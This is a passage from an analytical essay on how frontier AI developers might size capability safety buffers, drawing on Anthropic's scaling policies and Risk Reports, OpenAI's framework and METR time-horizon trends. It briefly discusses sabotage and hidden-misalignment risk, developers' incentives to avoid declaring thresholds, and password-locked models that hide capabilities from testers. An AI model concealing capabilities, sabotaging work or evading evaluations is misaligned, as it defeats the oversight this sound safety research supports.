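Splitting the factor of 100 changed nothing by itself, since the four defaults still multiply to 100. That makes this the easier model for an AI developer to copy. The developer could label the parts of its existing buffer, keep the total, and replace one part at a time as data arrive. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer left a factor of 1.5 after growth. Shared equally, that would have been only about 1.14 each for elicitation, enhancement and noise, and listing these allowances would have led readers to ask whether 1.14 was enough.

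The toxicologists also partly address the worry that four allowances give a company four numbers to bargain over. The default stays until someone produces data that meet the guidance's standards, including enough subjects and a measurement relevant to the harmful effect. However, someone independent has to judge whether the data qualify. METR warned in its protocol that developers who revise their tests after crossing a threshold may face intense pressure to build new ones that give the result they want, and it called for outside experts to examine the revisions. Developers would face the same pressure when revising an allowance.

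### What the engineers and toxicologists had

Both fields can repeat their measurements. Concrete producers routinely crush samples from ordinary production, and toxicologists can give the same dose to another group of rats. AI developers can measure benchmark noise by rerunning a test, and they can pay several teams to elicit the same model's capabilities. Growth and later enhancement are harder to measure repeatedly, because there is only one history of AI progress and each model has only one period after its release.

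The other two fields also measure things that stay much the same, which is probably their most serious difference from AI. This year's concrete of a given grade behaves like last year's, and a rat's kidneys work as they did in 1993. An AI model's weights don't change after release, but the techniques people apply to them do. METR considers a developer's own team failing to get much more out of a model in a month to be moderately good evidence that nobody else will easily do so. It adds that general progress with AI agents might later make the improvement much easier. An allowance based on last year's scaffolds could therefore be too small this year, even if the developer measured it perfectly.

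AI developers also have no agreed target failure rate. The Eurocodes set a target reliability index of β = 3.8 and derive all their partial factors from it. Toxicology has no equivalent target for its hundredfold safety factor as a whole, although the 2005 guidance asks assessors to cover a stated percentile of the population when they measure differences between people. For AI, METR gave the example that each company might impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its whole lifetime, which might require less than 0.1% for the next few scale-ups. METR did not endorse the figure and noted that most industries would not tolerate so much risk.

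Even with an agreed limit on the risk of catastrophe, a developer would need to know how often a model that passes the capability threshold causes one before it could size the buffer. Nobody has data on this. If one such model in ten caused a catastrophe, a 0.1% limit would let the buffer fail 1% of the time. If only one in a hundred did, the buffer could fail 10% of the time and be much smaller.

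The threshold itself may also be in the wrong place, and none of the four allowances covers this. METR thought that most of the uncertainty in its protocol would be about where to set the threshold, and that tightening the confidence interval from 95% to 99% would therefore matter little. In METR's August 2025 draft of its sample policy, the example threshold for AI research was a model that completes half of realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more. The November version raised the eight hours to 40. Both figures are illustrative, and METR may have raised the number partly because the code requires a tier that current models have not reached. Still, the change is a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings, which is about twice the benchmark noise in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that month.

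## The case for overall judgement without a numerical buffer

If a threshold can move by a factor of five between two drafts, it matters little whether the allowance for noise is 1.1 doublings or 1.3. People who favor overall judgment go further and argue that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities well enough for any numerical margin to mean much. They would have experts weigh all the evidence and write down their reasoning so that others can check it.

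The best argument for overall judgement is that the basic inequality requires a measured capability, *m*, which isn't always available. Anthropic described this problem in February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

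If a model answers every question correctly, the developer learns only that *m* is at least as high as the hardest question. Adding allowances to this lower bound doesn't give the developer the upper bound it needs. Tests of AI research have run into a similar problem. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated. Harder tests would help until models passed those too. The developer would still have evidence such as laboratory trials and expert opinion, but nobody knows how to convert that evidence into doublings.

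### Forecasts without figures

Anthropic moved toward judgment in October 2024, when it replaced the sixfold buffer with a duty to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version to take this approach, required staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible post-training techniques advanced surprisingly fast. A technique counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure.

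To show this, staff first identified the most likely ways for someone to cause serious harm. They then ran tests to show that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker couldn't elicit them. They also made informal forecasts of how far elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would score on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. Together with the unquantified headroom for theft and fine-tuning, these forecasts address much of what the enhancement and growth allowances would cover, but no rule converted them into a numerical buffer. Anthropic hoped to improve the forecasts enough to rely on them when judging risk.

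The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the argument was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This default served partly as a buffer, because enough doubt would trigger the stronger safeguards whatever the test score was. Anthropic expected there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule it out.

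The default works only if decision-makers admit their doubts. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the work people gave it, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

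Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic kept only the higher of its two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case for safety at the lower one. It therefore no longer had to rule out the lower level, which had become hard to do. A numerical buffer below the threshold wouldn't have prevented this change.

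### Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains no numerical buffer, although it uses numbers to define its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If effective compute normally rose ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold rise, or two years of progress in one.

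Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to describe the threats, the evidence about the models' capabilities and the safeguards in place. It then assesses the remaining risk, discusses whether any thresholds have been crossed and explains why the benefits justify going ahead.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such an argument looks like. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, has eight main claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim. Anthropic judges that two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion follows only if the four lines are at least partly independent. A developer with separate allowances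 also has to ask how independent they are before combining them, but it can use its numbers to calculate how much the answer matters.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the report's sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons as less formalized. A capability buffer would probably be most useful in those areas, since the arguments about them depend more directly on what a model can do.

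Judgment can still lead a company to act early. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one. In November 2026, the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and compares it with the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. In that document, Anthropic did not consider the model itself to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic therefore acted early without a growth allowance. But outsiders couldn't have worked out the date from the policy, and they can't easily tell whether the announcement should have come months earlier.

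### Testing again instead of leaving room

If capability doubles every four months, testing every three months instead of every six cuts the growth allowance from 1.5 doublings to 0.75.

A developer can also reassess after certain events instead of on a fixed schedule. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The growth allowance then depends on the size of the capability gain that triggers reassessment. A developer that retests after every gain of half a doubling needs an allowance of half a doubling, plus any further gain while it tests and reacts, even if progress speeds up.

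This works only if the developer notices the jump, and the measurement needed to detect it is noisy. Anthropic also hasn't defined "significantly". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that three to six months is a long time when new models come out every two months. He was less worried once he understood that the extra analyses would fill the gaps. For internal models, though, the 30 days start at the determination, not at first use, so employees might work with a model for weeks before the analysis appears. A growth allowance makes the developer act before a model reaches the threshold, rather than find out from a late reassessment that the model has already passed it.

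The developer must also be able to act on a bad result. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could respond by blocking some of a model's answers, substituting a weaker model in one subject, or withdrawing the model. None of these measures works on stolen or published weights. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards of a model with released weights might never pass adversarial testing, because fine-tuning can probably remove them easily.

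Anthropic informally estimates that post-training improvements are worth a factor of three a year. At that rate, if a company retests a model on its own servers every six months and needs another month to withdraw it, the enhancement allowance has to cover seven months of improvement, or a factor of 3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9. If a thief keeps improving a stolen copy for two years, the factor is about nine. Testing the original every week would reduce the allowance for the company's copy but not for the stolen one. Reassessment can therefore replace much of the growth allowance and, for a model that stays on the company's servers, some of the enhancement allowance.

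### OpenAI's process

OpenAI combines fixed test scores with judgment. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets "indicator thresholds" for automated tests, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. These resemble alert levels, but the framework gives no general figure for the distance between an indicator threshold and its capability threshold.

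The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper testing before it decides whether the model has reached the threshold. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or their delegate, who makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process. Events such as offering fine-tuning or releasing a model's weights also trigger a new review if the old one no longer applies.

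The indicator thresholds give outsiders slightly more to check than Anthropic's current policy does, because OpenAI has to choose them before it sees the results. But deciding whether a high score means the model is dangerous still requires judgment.

### Commercial pressure

A critic of Anthropic's 2024 policy worried about the chief executive's incentive to deploy, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say. A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Mowshowitz wrote that if a company only has to produce a safety case that convinces itself, "you can always do that". He also pointed out that version 3.0 contains no check that a model must pass before release.

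Fixed rules don't remove this pressure. Under Anthropic's earlier policies, announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company an incentive not to announce it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers it an advantage that a Risk Report can't block a release, because this makes an honest report more likely. That is plausible, but a frank report may then have no effect.

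Publication gives more people a chance to object. Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version and show the full report to at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns anonymously. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, so their comments may arrive after the decision.

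Anthropic has arranged more review than this minimum. METR has already reviewed part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it made no redactions. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company.

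Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, provides some recent evidence for this, reporting that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company did this on its own judgment, without a numerical buffer forcing it to, but it can also end the pause on its own judgment.

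The remaining reply is that each report must review earlier ones. Anthropic must discuss any safeguards that turned out differently from its description, and whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. In August it disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The affected traffic included 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic revised its earlier verdict on biological weapons as a result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

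A rating of "low" is much harder to grade, however, than whether a filter was running. One would expect a year without a catastrophe if the risk was low, but also if it was several times higher. Anthropic's safety goals are easier to check. One was to build an automated system at least as good at getting past the company's weapons filters as everyone in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic marked this goal as complete in October, after comparing the system with the program (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

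The informal forecasts in version 2.2 would have allowed a similar check on judgments about capability, since anyone with the predicted and actual scores could have compared them. Version 3.4 doesn't require such forecasts. Publishing forecasts would give the experts a track record even if Anthropic never returned to a numerical buffer.

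## Can growth between assessments be sized from trend data?

Growth is the easiest of the four allowances to check against a track record, because METR has published time horizons for models released since 2019. Anyone can fit a trend to those figures, extend it to the next test, and later compare the prediction with the result.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a metric that rises with the capability in question.
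2. Plot its logarithm against the models' release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time, *D*.
3. Count the months, *t*, from the version of the model that the developer tested to the day it could act on the next test result. Expected growth is *t*/*D* doublings.
4. Add a margin for forecast error.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time for time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months (6/3.6 = 1.7 doublings), compared with a factor of 1.8 at the seven-month doubling time METR published in 2025.

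However, *t* should be longer than six months even if the developer tests every six months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because runs crash and people must check the results for cheating. If the test takes two weeks and putting safeguards in place takes another month, *t* is 7.5 months, and expected growth rises to 2.1 doublings, or a factor of 4.2.

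Forecast error has at least two parts. The true growth rate may differ from the fitted one, and the effect of that error grows with *t*. Any single model may also land above or below the line, however short the interval. If the two errors are independent, the allowance is

*g* = *t*/*D* + *z*√((*tσ*ᵣ)² + *σ*ₘ²),

where *σ*ᵣ is the standard deviation of the growth rate, *σ*ₘ is the scatter of individual models around the trend, and *z* is the number of standard deviations the developer wants to cover.

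METR (2026) gives some idea of the first error. In its January revision of the time-horizon data, one doubling time was 131 days, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161. Growth at the fast end of that interval is about 22% quicker than the central estimate. A 3.6-month doubling time gives 2.08 doublings over 7.5 months, and 22% of that is 0.46. Suppose the scatter of individual models needs another 0.6 doublings (an invented figure). The combined margin is √(0.46² + 0.6²) = 0.76. Adding it to the 2.08 expected doublings gives a total growth allowance of about 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven.

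Testing every three months instead would lower *t* to 4.5 months and the allowance to 1.9 doublings. Halving the interval reduces the allowance by only about a third because the time needed to test and react and the scatter both stay the same.

### The choice of metric

A poor metric can miss growth altogether. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on measurements including pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

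According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which would suggest it was more capable, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A developer that sized its growth allowance from loss would have expected almost no change between the three Sonnet models.

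Time horizons do include the gains from reinforcement learning, and their growth rate is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount cancels out in comparisons between models, so it changes the measured model's estimated distance from the capability threshold but not the growth allowance.

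Growth on benchmarks may not match growth in practical work, though. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If dangerous projects are as messy as research inside these companies, an allowance based on the benchmark trend is probably too large. The developer would then act earlier than it needs to, which is safer than acting too late but still has drawbacks.

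### How the allowance goes out of date

METR's January revision shows how much the estimate of growth can change before a developer tests any new model. METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, fixed or removed some faulty tasks, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and then refitted the trend.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 1.9× |
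| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 2.2× |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 2.6× |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 3.2× |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 4.2× |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | about 3.6 months | 3.2× |

The first five rows describe models that were public by January 2026. METR rounds the 196 days to seven months. The new tasks alone made progress since 2023 look faster, mainly because they lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%.

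A developer that can choose the starting date could therefore justify either a 1.9-fold or a 4.2-fold allowance. Supporters of a single buffer worry about this kind of bargaining. Fixing the tasks and the period in advance would prevent some of it, but would also make the developer slower to notice a real change of pace.

AI progress probably did speed up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering.

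Part of the apparent speed may come from measuring progress in human task time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely increased between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes on METR's revised tasks, so a trend that starts in 2023 includes this easier range, which models with horizons of several hours have already passed.

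The shape of the trend is also uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves, some accelerating, and found that all four matched METR's data equally well but diverged in the long run. Steady exponential growth reached a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while an accelerating curve reached it between mid-2028 and early 2032. The choice of curve matters much less over a six-month interval.

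### The same calculation in effective compute

A growth allowance measured in effective compute depends on the growth rate of computing power multiplied by the rate of improvement from better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with about a sixth of the computing power.

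It is hard to tell from outside the companies how fast training compute is growing. Kaplan writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have typically been too high. A reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that this covers only "most" of the models, so the company's largest ones may have used more. The table therefore uses three assumed growth rates for compute, each combined with the sixfold gain from better methods.

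| Yearly growth in training compute (assumed) | Effective compute after a year | After six months | Time to grow fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 2.4× | 9.3 months |
| 2× | 12× | 3.5× | 6.7 months |
| 4× | 24× | 4.9× | 5.2 months |

The last column shows when Anthropic's old rule of testing after every fourfold rise would have required a new test. At the highest of the three rates, a six-month schedule would test almost a month after that date.

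Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, a developer or regulator that tracks only the size of training runs will miss most of the growth. Even with no increase in training compute, better methods would use up a sixfold buffer in a year.

Outsiders can overestimate compute without overestimating growth. If they put every model's compute at three times the true value, the ratio between one model and the next is still correct. But an error that changes between models distorts the growth estimate. Someone who believes that training compute quadrupled when it stayed flat will credit compute with gains that came from better methods. That person will then expect progress to slow if chips run short, and will set the next growth allowance too low.

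### Checking the trend against later models

METR published its seven-month trend in March 2025, so later models provide a fair test of it. The leading model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. Extending the trend from that figure gives the following predictions for four models that were at the frontier when they came out. The measurements for the first three come from METR, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

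| Model | Months later | Predicted | Measured (95% interval) | Shortfall of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 | 71 min | 121 min (74–201) | 0.8 doublings |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 102 min | 214 min (117–480) | 1.1 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 146 min | 320 min (170–729) | 1.1 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) | 2.0 doublings |

All four predictions fell below the lower end of their METR intervals. The errors aren't independent, because every prediction starts from METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The interval for that estimate ran from 32 to 106 minutes, and starting from 106 minutes would bring all four predictions inside their intervals, though the last only just.

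Still, a six-month allowance based on this trend, with no margin for error, would have covered only 0.9 doublings. By the release of GPT-5, less than six months later, the frontier had grown by 1.8. The faster trend from January 2026, with a doubling time of 131 days, also underestimated the next record. It gives about 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, half of what METR measured.

METR's November 2025 projection for OpenAI's models did better because it included a wide margin, with a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to that figure in February, two months early. This didn't disprove the projection, since Claude is another company's model, but a developer that had applied the same worst case to the whole frontier would have had almost no margin left.

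Individual forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours, 1.8 doublings short of that. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later estimated that the acceleration at Anthropic was about twofold.

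Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40. After seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6 a month later, she decided this was far too low, and in March she guessed more than 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes it impossible to grade either forecast properly, but so far the first one looks closer, which illustrates how easy it is to overreact to a single jump, especially a noisy one.

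Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is the same rate, so it shows no slowdown yet.

These forecasts are too few to set a 95% limit. But errors of one to two doublings over five to twelve months have been common, so the worked example's margin of 0.76 looks too small. A margin of one doubling would raise the 7.5-month allowance to about 3.1 doublings, or a factor of 8.5.

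### Ceilings and jumps

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length and finding the length at which it crosses 50%. This works badly once a model can do most of the longest tasks, because the crossing point then depends on a handful of tasks. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The interval for its time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, about twice the growth one would now expect in six months. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

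A ceiling like this can hide growth completely. If two successive models both solve nearly every task, the trend appears to flatten, and a developer that recalculates its allowance from that trend will reduce it at the wrong time. Switching to harder tasks breaks the series, and such tasks are difficult to calibrate. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January revision and relied on estimates for the rest.

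Another problem is that models arrive in discrete steps, and a smooth line through several years of releases gives little information about the size of the next one. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the measured time horizon rose by 1.2 doublings, compared with the 0.6 expected from the 131-day trend. Some of the difference is surely noise, and a developer with a separate noise allowance should avoid counting it twice.

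After a jump, it's often unclear whether the pace of growth has also changed. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one large step at Claude Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged trend. When METR added unreleased models to the same graph, a faster trend fit better. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and thought it consistent with both a jump at Mythos and faster growth afterwards, at 1.63 times the previous rate.

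The two explanations call for different allowances. If Mythos was a one-time step, the allowance for expected growth can return to the old rate, but the margin for scatter must be large enough to cover another step of that size. If the slope has changed, the allowance for expected growth must be higher in every future interval. A developer that can't tell which explanation is right needs both the higher growth allowance and the larger margin for scatter.

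### One developer's next model

METR's trend follows the best model from any company, but a developer needs to know how much better its own next model will be, and that can be quite different.

Suppose a company is six months behind the frontier when it tests a model, and its next model, six months later, catches up. The company has made a year's worth of frontier progress in six months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 3.3 doublings instead of the 1.7 expected from the trend. Companies that are behind can often catch up like this because they can copy published methods and buy more chips. A company that has just set the record with an unusually good model may gain less than the trend with its next one.

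A developer knows more about its own models than outsiders do. It knows how much computing power it plans to use, how unfinished versions of the next model are performing, and which methods have worked in small experiments. Public trends also leave out models that a company uses only internally. METR doesn't claim to cover all public releases either, and it lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models for which it has no time horizon.

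The growth allowance should start from the developer's plans for its next model and use the frontier trend as a check. A planned tenfold increase in training compute would need a larger allowance whatever the trend was. If the plans imply less growth than the trend, the developer should have to explain why.

### Whether warning signs come early enough

An allowance measured in doublings of a general metric protects against a particular danger only if weaker signs of the dangerous capability appear first. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what this requires. The weaker capability must be a prerequisite for the dangerous one, so that no model can skip it. Testers must be able to get the model to show it. The gap in time and compute between the two must be large enough for the developer to notice the first and stop before the second.

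A developer can use the last condition to set a testing schedule. If a warning sign reliably appeared two doublings before the danger, the developer would have 14 months of warning on the old trend but only 7.2 on the new one. Subtracting two weeks for the test and a month to react from the 7.2 months leaves 5.7 months between tests, with no margin for error. A six-month schedule that was comfortable in early 2025 would now be too slow.

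Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet justify assuming a time gap between the appearance of two capabilities, because no method predicts the gap's size or even whether it exists. Two capabilities may appear together if both depend on the same underlying improvement. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are likely, for example that a model will learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But we can't tell from the order alone how much time will separate the two.

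Time horizons are too coarse to fill this gap. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its time horizon of a little over 2 hours was an average over tasks it could do reliably and tasks it couldn't do at all. A dangerous project of the same length could have been in either group. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, so a growth rate probably transfers between fields better than a forecast of when a model will reach a given level.

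This criticism applies to all three positions, since a single buffer and an expert's judgment also depend on advance warning of danger. It still limits what calibration can achieve. A developer can estimate how much a general metric will grow between assessments, but it needs separate evidence that the gap between the warning signs it tests for and the danger itself is larger than that growth. For biological weapons, such evidence would have to come largely from experts' forecasts and laboratory trials.

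### When AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a fitted trend means assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. That assumption is weakest if AI systems are themselves speeding up research.

Progress already seems to be accelerating. METR studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

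Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also cautioned that training too closely to benchmarks, or Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in earlier years, could have made the acceleration look larger than it was.

The size of the allowance depends a good deal on which growth estimate is used. A period that would have brought one doubling at the earlier pace would bring 1.9 doublings at METR's central estimate, 2.8 at the upper end of its interval, and 1.1 under the alternative method with the lowest estimate. The change would be just as large in effective compute. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled from a factor of six a year, it would reach a factor of 36 a year, and better methods alone would use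 up a sixfold buffer in six months.

Growth can also speed up between assessments. If it starts at one doubling every 3.6 months and the pace doubles over a year, expected growth in 7.5 months is 2.6 doublings instead of 2.1. A moderate extra margin could cover that difference. Over two years, the same acceleration gives 14.4 doublings instead of 6.7, and no margin that a company would accept could cover that. Trend data can therefore support a growth allowance for a few months, provided the developer keeps refitting the trend, but not for several years.

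Growth is also harder to size near the threshold for automated AI research, because models contribute more to research as they approach it. The growth rate then depends on the capability that the developer is measuring, but the basic inequality treats *m* and *g* as separate quantities that one can add. A developer would need a larger growth allowance the closer its model came to the threshold, and data from weaker models would understate the allowance needed.

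## Can the elicitation shortfall be measured?

A growth forecast starts from a test score, and that score may already be too low on the day of the test. A model that completes a task without cheating or having memorized the answer can do the task, but a failure shows only that it couldn't do the task with the instructions, tools and time it was given. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) therefore distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that includes a whole dictionary is not, because it supplies the skill. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

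Elicitation is the work of raising that bound. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers write prompts that encourage planning, give the model a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, put the model inside a scaffold, or have several copies criticize each other's work. They can also fine-tune the model to remove refusals or improve its performance on similar tasks, and allow it more attempts and tokens.

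Testers then have to decide what to do about the remaining failures. METR (2024) suggested sorting them by how easily someone could fix them. Some failures are spurious, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. Testers should fix these or count the run as a success. Other failures look real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to fix these on practice tasks, but let them stand in the final test. Some failures involve trade-offs. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may do worse on other tasks.

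METR called these guidelines reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It also warned that testers may overestimate a model if they wrongly classify a failure as spurious. A score corrected for failures judged spurious is an estimate of what the model could do and is no longer strictly a lower bound.

### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much elicitation adds to agents' performance, using models that are long out of date. METR tested the agents on 195 tasks from 12 families, including repairing servers, building simple websites and answering hard science questions. It had not used any of these tasks while developing the agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and performance had leveled off by that point.

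| Agent | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training (June 2023 version), basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same June 2023 version, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |
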